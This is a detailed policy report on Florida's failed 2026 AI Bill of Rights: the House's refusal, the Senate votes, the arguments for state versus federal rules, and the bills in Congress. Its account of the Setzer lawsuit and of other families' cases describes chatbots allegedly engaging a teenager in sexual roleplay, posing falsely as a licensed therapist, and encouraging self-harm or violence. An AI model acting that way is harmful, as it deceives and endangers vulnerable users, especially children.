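DeSantis removed that obstacle on 15 April, five days before the session was due to begin. His amended proclamation added two subjects. One was protecting Floridians from the dangers of AI, including an AI Bill of Rights and any public records exemptions needed for investigations. The other was "medical freedom", meaning a bill similar to one the Senate had passed in March. The March bill would have let parents refuse school vaccines on grounds of conscience and let pharmacists sell ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, without a prescription. The amendment also rescheduled the session to run from 10 a.m. on 28 April to 11:59 p.m. on 1 May.

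DeSantis (2026) wrote in the proclamation that the Legislature "must act to safeguard the rights and well-being of our citizens". The statement put political pressure on lawmakers but had no legal force.

On the same day, Albritton (2026), in *Special Session Update and Planning*, told senators that Brodeur would file a bill identical to SB 482 and that Senator Clay Yarborough would do the same for the vaccine bill. The attached schedule had the Senate meeting on all four days. Brodeur filed SB 2-D on Friday 24 April. House members therefore had thirteen days' notice that an AI bill was coming and could read the full text four days before the session. Most of that text had been public since early March.

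### 28 April by the clock

The House refused the bill before the Senate met. WLRN's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis' AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills on first day* (2026) puts Perez's announcement on Tuesday morning, minutes after the House opened. Bloomberg Government's story on the refusal is timestamped 10:38 a.m. Tallahassee time (2:38 p.m. UTC). The governor's call set the opening for 10 a.m., so Perez must have spoken within about 38 minutes of that time, at least 82 minutes before the Senate convened at noon. The Senate times below come from its journal and from the roll call, which the Florida Senate (2026) stamped 12:22 p.m.

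| Time | Chamber | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | Both | Start of the session under the governor's call |
| By 10:38 a.m. | House | Perez announces that the House will not take up AI or vaccines |
| 12:00 noon | Senate | Albritton opens the sitting |
| 12:22 p.m. | Senate | Senators pass SB 2-D, 37–1 |
| 12:22–12:25 p.m. | Senate | Senators pass SB 4-D, the confidentiality bill, 33–4 |
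| 12:25 p.m. | Senate | Senators adjourn for the day to hold committee meetings |
| Later that day | House | The House receives SB 2-D and refers it to a subcommittee |

According to WLRN, Perez told members that nobody had filed a bill on either subject before the session began. "Consequently," he said, "we will not be taking up those issues." He said the House would vote on the congressional map on Wednesday and members could go home that afternoon. He later argued to reporters that AI was a matter for the federal government.

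The Senate had very little time to debate SB 2-D. In the 22 minutes before the vote, senators heard a prayer, watched the Chief Justice swear in new member Brian Nathan, listened to the governor's two proclamations and gave four bills their first reading. Nathan, who had won a special election on 24 March, voted for the bill minutes after taking his oath.

SB 2-D was also on the Senate Rules Committee's 2 p.m. agenda, but Senator Kathleen Passidomo, who chaired the committee, asked for unanimous consent to withdraw the bill from it. Nobody objected, including Grall, who later argued that the bill was too weak and cast the only vote against it. Senators then agreed by two-thirds votes to hold the second and third readings immediately.

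This haste matters less than it would for a new proposal, because senators had passed the same bill in March, after two committees approved earlier versions. But by the final vote, the House had already said it would not take up the bill, so the vote could not have been a serious attempt to send it to the governor unless Perez changed his mind. The vote did put 37 senators on record in favor, two more than in March.

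### The vote on confidentiality

SB 4-D passed less easily. It needed two-thirds of the 37 votes cast, or at least 25, and got 33. Lori Berman, a Democrat, and the Republicans Don Gaetz, Ileana Garcia and Grall voted no. Berman, Gaetz and Garcia had just voted for SB 2-D, so they seem to have objected to the confidentiality rules rather than to regulating AI. Senator Tina Polsky, a Democrat who had also supported SB 2-D, does not appear on either side in the journal's count for SB 4-D.

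SB 4-D could not have had any effect without SB 2-D, which would have created the sections of Florida law that SB 4-D amended.

After the House refused, the Senate still passed the AI bill, which nearly all senators supported, but it did not pass everything the governor had asked for. Senators postponed his vaccine bill on 28 April and ended the session without voting on it.

### What the House did pass

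The House produced only one substantial measure, the congressional map. Representative Jenna Persons-Mulicka filed it as HB 1-D on Monday 27 April, one day before the session began. A select committee approved it on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the House passed it 83–28 in a floor session of less than 90 minutes, and no Republican joined the debate (Perry, 2026, *Florida House approves DeSantis’ congressional redistricting map*). The map could give Republicans as many as four more seats in Congress.

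The Senate set aside its own version of the map and passed the House's bill 21–17 the same day. It then adjourned for good at 3:04 p.m., more than two days before the end date in the governor's call. SB 2-D died that day, 29 April, after one day in its House subcommittee. DeSantis signed the map on 4 May, according to the Florida Senate's *HB 1-D* (2026).

Senators' support had almost no effect on which of the governor's priorities survived. The measure that became law passed the Senate by four votes, while the one that died passed by 36.

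### Did the House need a bill of its own?

Perez said nobody had filed a bill, which was true only of the House. Brodeur had filed SB 2-D in the Senate four days before the session began, and WLRN added "in the House" in brackets when it quoted Perez. The lack of a House bill would explain the refusal only if it had prevented the House from acting, and there is fairly strong evidence that it did not.

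The House could have taken up the Senate's bill. AI was within the governor's call, so no special consent was necessary. The House gave SB 2-D a first reading and sent it to a subcommittee on 28 April, which shows that a Senate bill could enter its process without a House companion. Under the 2022–2024 rules, that subcommittee would have needed only two hours' notice to meet during a special session. However, House committees may meet only at times the Speaker has authorized.

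The House also had time for a full vote. The Florida Constitution requires each chamber to read a bill on three separate days unless two-thirds of the chamber waives the rule. SB 2-D had its first House reading on Tuesday, so readings on Wednesday and Thursday would have met the requirement without a waiver. The governor's call ran until Friday night, but the House would have had to stay a day longer than Perez had planned.

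A member apparently could also have filed a House bill before the session. The 2022–2024 rules set a filing deadline for the regular session but none specifically for special sessions. Read literally, the rule would bar any general bill that missed the January deadline from getting a first reading, even in a special session. The House did not apply it that way in April, when HB 1-D, a general bill, had its first reading the day after Persons-Mulicka filed it.

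An AI bill would have faced an extra step because the House's bill-drafting office, whose staff work for the Speaker, must prepare most bills but not redistricting bills. The drafting would have been easy, though, since a member could have given the office the text the Senate passed on 4 March.

Perez's position has some merit. A House bill has a House sponsor who can explain it and negotiate changes, and a four-day session is a poor time to study a long bill for the first time. But the House had the whole regular session to examine the subject properly, and HB 1395 was in a subcommittee for more than eight weeks.

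HB 1395 is the best evidence of whether a House filing in April would have changed anything. A House member filed that bill on time in the winter, with wording identical to the Senate's original, and the subcommittee never voted on it. A second filing in April would have gone for referral to the same Speaker, who had made clear since at least early March that he did not want the state to act.

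## The case for a Florida law

Supporters of the bill argued that chatbots were already harming children and that parents had no good way to supervise those conversations. They said the bill fit Florida's usual role, since states had always policed fraud and protected minors, and that Congress had passed no law that would provide these protections instead. CBS News' *Florida Senate backs "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights"* quotes Leek at the first committee hearing, on 21 January, saying that if neither the state nor Congress acted, "those protections won't exist for Florida's children and vulnerable adults."

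The bill had support well beyond the governor's usual allies. At that hearing, the Christian Family Coalition and the Florida AFL-CIO, a labor federation, backed it. Senator Carlos Guillermo Smith, a Democrat from Orlando, called parts of it a move in the right direction but wanted clearer definitions of AI and chatbots. The February rewrite tightened the chatbot definition. The position of House Democrats was less clear. Hunschofsky had filed her own chatbot bill, but the party's leader in the House, Fentrice Driskell of Tampa, shared Perez's worry about a patchwork of state rules, according to WPTV's *Not dead yet* (2026).

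### The death of Sewell Setzer III

Leek opened the floor debate on 4 March by quoting the words "Come home. Come home, my sweet king." He told senators that a chatbot had sent them to a 14-year-old Orlando boy who had begun to consider suicide, Russon reported. The boy was Sewell Setzer III, whose mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, had spoken at DeSantis's launch of the proposal in The Villages and joined him again at a roundtable 11 days later.

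Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. He talked mostly to chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. Legal Newsline reports that, according to his mother's lawsuit, the app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. The suit also alleged that his mental health declined severely soon after he started using the app. His parents hired a therapist. He died in February 2024.

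Garcia described the conversations to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025. In her written statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she said the chatbots had engaged her son in sexual roleplay. His chatbot "companion" had presented itself as a romantic partner and, falsely, as a licensed psychotherapist. When he confided suicidal thoughts, it urged him to "come home" to it and did not tell him to talk to a human being. On his last night, he asked what would happen if he came home right then, and the chatbot replied, "Please do, my sweet king."

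Leek's version combines the final exchange with earlier conversations. In Garcia's account, neither message in the final exchange mentions suicide, and a program playing a lover could have produced that reply as one more line of romance. Her allegation about the earlier conversations is more serious for the company, because the boy had disclosed the danger in them and, she said, the platform had no mechanism to protect him or notify an adult.

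### The lawsuit and how it ended

In October 2024, Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. She also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which held licensing rights to the technology. She told the subcommittee that hers was the first wrongful death suit in the United States against an AI company over a child's suicide.

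Her case was largely about the chatbots' design. She said the company had given them human mannerisms, constant flattery and a detailed memory of the user to hold children's attention. One court order in the case noted that the characters stuttered and typed sounds such as "Uhm". Some of these features resemble those in the bill's definition of a companion chatbot, particularly memory and the ability to sustain a personal dialogue.

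The company asked the judge to dismiss the case on free speech grounds, arguing that Garcia should lose even if everything she alleged was true. According to AEI, Character Technologies made two main points. The first was that courts had consistently thrown out negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The second was that a win for Garcia would violate other users' right to receive what the chatbots wrote, partly because she wanted a court order that would change how the product worked.

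Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025 and let most of the case go ahead:

- She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output is speech "at this stage", though the company could still assert its users' right to receive that output, according to the Free Speech Center at MTSU.
- She treated the app as a product, so Garcia could sue over defects in it. This did not extend to "ideas or expressions within the app", in the words of the order that Law360 quotes.
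- She allowed claims against Google over its alleged role in developing the technology.
- She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported.

Free speech advocates disliked the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory", and the group filed a brief arguing that the Constitution protects AI output just as it protects expression made with any other tool. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found it strange that the company could rely on listeners' rights when it was not a listener and had not clearly claimed to be the publisher. He also noted the importance of the words "at this stage", which left the question open for later in the case.

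On 7 January 2026 Conway dismissed the suit after the two sides agreed to settle, and gave them 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Google and Character.AI also agreed to settle suits from families in Colorado, New York and Texas, the Associated Press (2026) reported. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

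When Leek read the line on the Senate floor eight weeks later, no jury had heard the evidence and no court had decided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. The May 2025 ruling established only that a family could bring such a claim, at least before one federal judge.

Garcia's lawsuit shows that Florida families already had some legal recourse without a new statute, which weakens the supporters' argument. But she could sue only after her son had died, the case took about 15 months, and it produced no rule that binds other companies. DeSantis and Leek wanted duties that would apply before anyone was hurt.

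In November 2025, before Leek filed his bill, Character.AI also stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025). That policy is stricter than the bill, which would have let any minor use the chatbots with a parent's consent. But the company can reverse its policy, and its competitors don't have to adopt it.

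### The other cases

Mandi Furniss, a mother from Texas, appeared with DeSantis in December and again at the Capitol on 6 March, a week before the regular session ended. She said her son had been a happy teenager who hugged her every night while she cooked dinner, until he began talking to a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged him to hurt himself and told him that his parents were the problem, according to WPTV's *Gov. Ron DeSantis warns state can't wait on Washington*. In December she had said that the chatbot also hinted that he should kill his parents, and that he had just left a psychiatric facility. She too filed a lawsuit involving Character.AI.

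By April, DeSantis was also citing messages between ChatGPT and the man accused of the 2025 Florida State University shooting, although the bill's rules on minors would not have covered the man, who was 20.

In both mothers' accounts, a teenager was in distress, a chatbot made things worse, and the parents learned the details too late. Both accounts concern the same platform, and the public has mainly the family's side of each. They are good evidence of what a badly designed companion chatbot may do to a vulnerable child, but they give little indication of how often this happens.

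### How much the cases can show about cause

Supporters offered few numbers. At the January hearing, Ryan Kennedy of the Florida Citizens Alliance told senators that one-third of children were choosing AI companions for "serious interactions". CBS News reported the figure without naming a survey behind it, and the figure depends heavily on which children the researchers asked and what they counted as serious. Garcia told Congress that her son's case was not "rare or isolated". She had spoken with other parents, and she cited a risk assessment of Character.AI by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews children's media. Such an assessment can show what a product is capable of, but it doesn't measure how many children come to harm.

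Heavy use by children would not prove harm. If Kennedy's figure is right and a third of teenagers use these products, about a third of the teenagers who die by suicide would be users even if chatbots had no effect. To show an effect, researchers would need to find that users fare worse than similar teenagers who do not use chatbots.

Comparing similar teenagers is difficult because unhappy ones may turn to chatbots for company, in which case the unhappiness came first. Garcia alleged in her lawsuit that her son's mental health declined after he started using the app, as one would expect if the app caused the harm. But adolescents' mental health can worsen for many reasons, and a single case can't show which were responsible. Studies that follow the same children over time can better separate the causes. Experiments that assign access at random can do better still, but no one could ethically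 run one on suicidal teenagers with a product that might endanger them. The cases also leave out children whom a chatbot comforted or steered toward help, since their parents have no reason to sue or testify.

Supporters can reasonably answer that a transcript in which a child talks about suicide and gets no warning or referral shows a fault in the product, whether or not the fault caused the death. Legislatures do not usually wait for population studies before dealing with a fault that could kill a child, particularly if the remedy is mild. Parental consent and an alert are fairly mild, at least for the family. The evidence supports this argument much better than it supports a general claim that companion chatbots make teenagers ill.

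### What parents could not see

Costeines reported that Brodeur made the second step of the argument on 28 April, saying, "Parents should know what their children are using." In March, Leek said that parental consent and regular reminders would go "a long way" toward making the technology transparent, according to the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

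Garcia's experience is the best support for this step. She told the subcommittee that even after she sued, she could not read what her son wrote in the minutes before his death. Her lawyers had reviewed the messages, but Character Technologies had claimed them as confidential trade secrets. She asked Congress to guarantee parents access to their children's data.

The bill's consent rule, transcript access and self-harm alerts addressed much of what she described, although a child could still have lied about his age.

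The bill fits one of its supporters' examples less well, because it would have let a chatbot keep advising people seeking mental health treatment as long as it disclosed that it was not human. On the day of the March vote, Albritton said it was "not moral for a computer to give advice" to such people, but the text the Senate passed that day left out the ban on "licensed" AI therapy from DeSantis's December plan.

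### Why the state

DeSantis treated the bill as a normal use of state power. In The Villages, he argued that setting guardrails for AI was a duty of the states as well as a right, according to Central Florida Public Media. At the December roundtable, he relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. He said Congress could block a state on some issues, but an executive order could not.

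This argument holds only until Congress acts, and a federal statute could have displaced Florida's law a year after it took effect. Supporters accepted that risk because they thought a law that protected children for a year was better than none. The parents who campaigned for the bill also wanted federal protection. Garcia had asked Congress to require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols, and to guarantee that state consumer protection and product liability law would remain in force.

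Brodeur made the more modest argument to senators that the bill's principles were not new. He said that systems that pretend to be human should not manipulate children, and that companies should not carelessly sell personal information or exploit a person's image without consent. Florida's existing laws on likenesses, data privacy and children's social media accounts largely support his claim.

Two supporters outside the Legislature made broader arguments. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, said at the March roundtable that government had set safety standards for "every other industry except the AI industry". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wrote after the House's second refusal that states had long served as "laboratories of democracy" when technology moved faster than federal policy. He granted in his Miami Herald opinion article, *House speaker failed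 Florida's parents by blocking AI Bill of Rights*, that a national framework could in theory bring consistency. By late March, states had passed dozens of AI laws, some with child safety rules, according to WYSU's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

Supporters also denied that they were defying the president. DeSantis said that Trump's order encouraged states to protect children. He said the order aimed to give American companies room to compete with China, and that China was not competing to build chatbots that hurt children. Leek said his bill's protections for minors and adults "are in line with what Trump wants". Their argument is most convincing for the rules on minors' accounts. An hourly notice to adults on every customer service bot, or a ban on disclosing users' data, is harder to describe as child safety.

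### Why not wait

Supporters argued that Florida should not wait for Congress to regulate AI. "If your plan is to wait for Congress, God help you," Leek told the Appropriations Committee on 18 February, according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026). DeSantis said at the Capitol in March, "There is no federal rule, guys. There's nothing." Congress had still not passed comprehensive AI legislation when the Florida House refused the bill again in April.

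Perez acknowledged the harm, telling reporters in March that "we don't want to see another life lost because of AI", but he expected the White House to deal with it. If states acted one by one, he said, children in the other states would stay unprotected. Supporters could reply that this is a reason for Congress to act too, and that children in Florida would be unprotected while they waited. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about what Florida would lose by going first and how soon federal protection would come, and Congress's record favored the supporters' view on timing.

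None of them presented the bill as a complete answer. Albritton said he did not want to stand in the way of technology. Senator Gayle Harrell, who voted for the bill, called it the beginning of a conversation that would last for years. Some of the opposition in the Senate came from people who wanted the bill to do more. Grall and Don Gaetz cast the two votes against it in March, and Grall had tried to make schools get a parent's permission before giving a student access to an AI tool. Leek preferred to let parents opt out because he worried that students with disabilities or limited English would lose tools they needed if their parents overlooked a form.

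### What the public wanted

DeSantis predicted that the House would suffer politically for doing nothing. Six days before the special session, he argued in Jacksonville that voters would not accept the explanation that the issue had not required attention, according to the Florida Phoenix's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting*.

Several polls are relevant here, and they differ in quality. Sachs Media, a communications firm, surveyed a random sample from the Florida voter file and published the results in *AI Week lands in FL* (2025). The University of North Florida also sampled from the voter file for two polls. Action News Jax's *UNF poll shows where Fla. voters stand on marijuana, AI, property taxes* (2026) reports the winter poll, and the university's own *UNF Poll* (2026) reports the summer one, which the university paid for itself. Stetson University's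 Center for Public Opinion Research used an online panel that was not a random sample for its *Poll* (2026), so its figures deserve more caution. The best national evidence is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

| Poll | Dates | People asked | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachs Media | November 2025 | Over 1,000 Florida voters | Should state government have a role in regulating AI? | 66% yes |
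| University of North Florida | February–March 2026 | 786 likely Florida voters | Specific rules, such as making chatbots identify themselves as AI | 86% support |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 1,330 US adults | Should the federal government or state governments "take the lead" on regulating AI? | 52% federal, 15% state, 33% not sure |
| Stetson | March–April 2026 | 848 Floridians | Vote on an amendment to regulate AI | 78% for, 12% against, 10% unsure |
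| University of North Florida | July 2026 | 848 likely Florida voters | Growth in the use of AI over the past year | 49% support, 49% oppose |

Floridians are evenly split on AI but agree by wide margins that it should be regulated. In Stetson's poll, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans said they would definitely or probably vote for the amendment. Nationally, 68% of adults told Annenberg in June and July that government had done too little to regulate AI, and 58% of Republicans agreed. In the same survey, 61% expected AI to have a negative effect on children's safety online over the next ten years, while 11% expected a positive one. The figures on children's safety are evidence of worry, which stories like Setzer's may have contributed to, but not of harm.

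Both sides could cite a poll on who should regulate AI. Annenberg's question favors Perez, and even among Republicans only 15% wanted the states to lead. The Sachs Media question favors DeSantis. The results are compatible, because a person can want the federal government to lead and still want Florida to have a role, especially while there is no federal law, but Annenberg did not offer that answer.

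No poll in the table named the bill or covered its central rule, parental consent for chatbot accounts. The 86% in the winter poll covers both chatbot disclosure and a ban on sexually explicit altered images, so it is a poor measure of opinion on either rule alone. As for DeSantis's prediction, Stetson asked Floridians to pick the most important issue in the 2026 election from a list that did not include AI. The cost of living was chosen by 39%, and only 2% chose "other".

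## The case for leaving AI rules to Washington

Perez told reporters on 28 April that DeSantis was "not wrong" to want to protect children from chatbots, and that the House wanted to protect them too, WGCU reported. But he objected to Florida writing the rules. He said AI was a national security concern, "bigger than just one state or one part of the country". Trump had issued an order putting the federal government in charge of it, he said, and Congress would address it "soon".

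Nine days earlier, he had said in a television interview that neither Trump's order nor the proposed federal legislation gave states a mandate to "have 50 different proposals on artificial intelligence", Caputo reported.

Garrison, who was due to succeed Perez as Speaker, agreed. He told reporters on 28 April that the "hope and expectation" was for the federal government to "take the lead and get something passed". His position is more conditional than Perez's, because it would be much weaker if Congress passed nothing. Representative Anna Eskamani, a Democrat from Orlando, told WGCU that she expected Congress to pass nothing, and blamed the influence of technology companies and the White House.

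### Why one set of rules might be better

A chatbot company usually offers the same product across the country. If Florida adds a rule, the company must either build a separate version for Floridians or apply the rule to everyone. A separate version would be awkward because the bill protects only residents, and residency depends on how long someone has lived in Florida, which a chatbot service would not normally know. The company would have to collect more information about where people live or guess from their internet connections.

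If companies apply the strictest state's rule everywhere, that state's legislators make policy for people in other states who cannot vote for them. S&P Global reported that critics of New York's RAISE Act, which sets audit and transparency requirements for large AI models, have complained that it makes the state a "de facto national regulator".

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than in the previous year, according to figures from the tracking firm Multistate.ai cited by S&P Global. Legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety alone by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose warned that the resulting patchwork could complicate compliance and still fail to protect children.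 Complying with fifty states' laws would also burden start-ups more than large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and engineers over millions of users.

These totals somewhat overstate the burden, because many bills never pass and an "AI-related" law may have nothing to do with chatbots. The basic argument is still sound, and it is a good reason to prefer one federal law to fifty state laws if both are available. In April 2026, however, the choice was between a Florida law and no law of this kind.

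The national security argument applies less well to this bill. Trump's order describes a race with foreign adversaries, and a state law that slowed the training or testing of advanced models could plausibly affect that race. The central rule in Florida's bill concerned who could open an account, and the bill would not have restricted how anyone trained a model or how capable the model could be. Its provision on government contracts, the part that dealt directly with foreign adversaries, would have extended an existing state policy.

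Perez was also right that no federal document told the states to act, but states do not need federal permission. His argument is better understood as advice to wait while Congress worked on the problem, and its strength depends on what Trump had ordered and how likely Congress was to pass a law.

### What Trump's order does

The order's text (Federal Register, 2025) supports Perez on the general aim. Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones". Until Congress created that standard, his administration would act against the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. The order gives federal agencies several ways to do so, mainly lawsuits and conditions on funding.

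The order told the attorney general to set up an "AI Litigation Task Force" within 30 days. Its only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. WGCU called it the "AI Litigation Council", a name that does not appear in the order. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department created the task force through an internal memo on 9 January 2026. Florida's regular session opened four days later.

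To block a law, the task force has to persuade a judge, and the order suggests three kinds of argument:

- the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce;
- existing federal regulations preempt it;
- it is unlawful for some other reason.

The first two would probably have failed against Florida's rules on minors' accounts. Courts are toughest on state laws that favor local businesses over outside competitors, and the bill treated companies in Miami and California the same. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The federal government also had no regulation on companion chatbot accounts that the bill could conflict with. A free speech challenge would have been more dangerous to the bill, but technology companies could have brought one themselves, as they had against Florida's social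 media law.

The order also required the Commerce Department to publish a review of state AI laws within 90 days, by 11 March 2026, and to identify the "onerous" ones. It defines "onerous" only as conflicting with the president's policy. At a minimum, the review had to identify laws that make AI models alter truthful output and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. LawAI, a legal research organization, expected the list to include Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which the order mentions by name.

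Florida's bill was not law, so it could not have been on the first list. If it had passed, the order's most obvious target would have been the bot notices, since they compel companies to disclose something. But the order's complaint about altered truthful output hardly applies to the notice, which is short and true and would have given users more accurate information about what they were talking to.

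The order makes states on the Commerce list ineligible for part of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for high-speed internet. The restriction covers "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building the networks, and applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that the administration's changes to the program were under legal dispute.

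The order told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could still qualify if it made a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it received the money. So if a federal agency had threatened to withhold an important grant, Florida could have suspended enforcement, and its residents would have been no less protected than they were without the bill.

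Perez had some reason for caution, because the administration had put its threats in writing and Florida had broadband money at stake. But the state would have lost that money only if the Commerce Department had put Florida's new law on a list and the funding condition had survived in court.

### The order's exemptions, applied to the bill

Section 8 of the order required two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for federal legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws. But they could not propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on state governments' purchase and use of AI, or on most matters concerning data centers.

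DeSantis and Leek had good reason to say that parts of the bill fitted Trump's plan. But DeSantis overstated the case when he said the order encouraged states to protect children. The exemptions apply only to the advisers' recommendation. They do not limit the task force, the Commerce review or the conditions on funding, so the Justice Department could sue over a child-safety law without breaching the order. The exemptions do not bind Congress either.

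Perez cited the president's wish for a single national policy as a reason not to pass the bill. The order weakens that argument, because in it the president had told his staff to leave state child-safety laws alone when they designed the policy.

The White House published the recommendation in March 2026 as its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework's exemption for child safety is narrower than the order's. The table shows how both documents apply to the parts of the bill that would have had legal force.

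| Part of the bill | Order, December 2025 | Framework, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' accounts with companion chatbots | Exempt as child safety | Unclear, because the rules apply only to chatbots |
| Bot notices to all users | Not exempt for adults | Open to preemption if Congress finds them unduly burdensome |
| Personal data | Not exempt, except perhaps for children's data | Probably open to preemption, because the ban applies only to AI companies |
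| AI likenesses | Not exempt | Unclear; the White House wants Congress to consider a federal law on the subject |
| AI in public schools | Exempt as state use, and arguably as child safety | Exempt as state use |
| AI in private schools | Arguably exempt as child safety | Unclear |
| Government contracts | Exempt as procurement | Exempt as procurement |

The uncertainty about minors' accounts comes from two passages in the framework. One is a recommendation that Congress not stop states from enforcing "their own generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on child sexual abuse material. A generally applicable law covers everyone who does a certain thing, whatever technology they use. Florida's rules would have applied only to companion chatbot platforms, so they do not fit that description.

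The other passage would preserve states' power to enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI companies, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers". The word "particular" could refer to laws written specifically for AI, which would protect Florida's rules, or it could just mean certain laws among the generally applicable ones. The second reading fits the rest of the sentence better, but the first fits Trump's order, which exempts "child safety protections" without requiring that they be general. The framework is not a law, so Congress would have to settle the question in a statute.

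The bill's best-known provision and two others therefore had a reasonable claim to protection under the president's own plan, but the bot notices, data rules and likeness rules did not. If the House had been worried only about conflict with Trump's order, it could have removed those parts and sent the rest back to the Senate.

### What the White House wanted from Congress

The framework supports Perez's claim that Washington intended to protect children. It recommends that Congress give parents tools to manage their children's accounts, privacy settings, screen time and exposure to content. It also calls for features that reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation, and "commercially reasonable" ways to establish a user's age, such as a statement from a parent.

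Much of this resembles the Florida bill, which would have let parents set time limits and hours of use. The White House asked for more in some respects, since Florida's bill had no method for checking age and no duty to reduce the risk of self-harm. The bill went further on access to transcripts and alerts to parents, which the framework does not mention. The two sides in Florida were fairly close on what protection for children should include.

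The framework's proposed limits on state power would also have allowed most of the bill. Two of them would bar states from regulating the development of AI and from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models, neither of which the bill did. A third would stop states from unduly burdening people's use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it. A company could have cited this limit against the consent rule, since a 15-year-old can write to a pen pal without a parent's formal permission. Florida could have replied that a program designed to hold a child's attention is different from a pen pal, and that parental consent is not an undue burden.

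Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026), in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, described the framework's recommendations as nonbinding. When the White House released it on 20 March, it hoped to work with Congress on legislation "in the next few months", according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When Perez said "soon" five weeks later, he was therefore repeating the administration's own timetable.

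He also had reasons to doubt it. In July 2025 the US Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Later that year an attempt to put a similar limit in the annual defense bill failed, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House releases AI policy framework focused on state regulations, power generation* (2026). In April, EDUCAUSE's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026) warned that Congress might not pass any legislation soon, especially in an election year. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology staff in higher education, thought child safety might move faster than preemption because it had bipartisan support.

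### Whether Congress acted

By early December 2026, more than seven months after Perez's prediction, Congress had not enacted a law on minors' use of AI chatbots or passed a general preemption of state AI laws. Some older federal laws do apply to chatbot companies, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. But no federal law requires a parent's consent for a 15-year-old's chatbot account, or requires a company to tell a parent when a teenager talks about suicide.

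Congress did make some progress. The table shows how far the main proposals got.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Require parental controls for chatbots, among many other online safety rules, and let states pass stricter laws | Passed the House on 29 June; not law |
| CHATBOT Act | Require a parent's consent for a teenager's account, and crisis referrals | Approved by a Senate committee on 5 August; not law |
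| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Bar state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years | Released on 4 June; not law |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws | In negotiation in mid-September; not law |

The KIDS Act got the furthest. The US House passed it 267 to 117, with 11 votes more than the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It combined 12 earlier bills. One of them, the SAFE BOTs Act, would make chatbots disclose that they are AI, advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous use, and stop posing as doctors or therapists, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*, which covered the package at the committee stage.

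In a compromise before the vote, U.S. House leaders changed the KIDS Act to permit state laws stricter than the federal standard. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, called the act "a floor, not the ceiling". House leaders also removed language that would have required verifiable parental consent for some safeguards. If the act had become law, Florida could still have enforced stronger protections, probably including its consent rule.

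Perez wanted Florida to wait for a single national rule, but the child-safety bill that advanced furthest in Congress would let each state add its own rules. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which seriously weakens his argument. Florida could have passed its bill in April and kept the bill's central rule under the federal act.

The Senate's proposal is closer to Florida's. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the CHATBOT Act by voice vote on 5 August, according to its *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, sponsored it with another Republican and two Democrats. The act would require companies to get a parent's consent before a teenager could open an account, and to offer family accounts through which parents could oversee their children's activity. Companies would also have to direct suicidal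 children to crisis services and, if there was a family account, notify the parents. Florida's bill also required parental consent and notification, but not referral to crisis services.

The committee also approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long a chatbot could keep its memory of a minor's conversations. The Florida bill had no such limit on memory.

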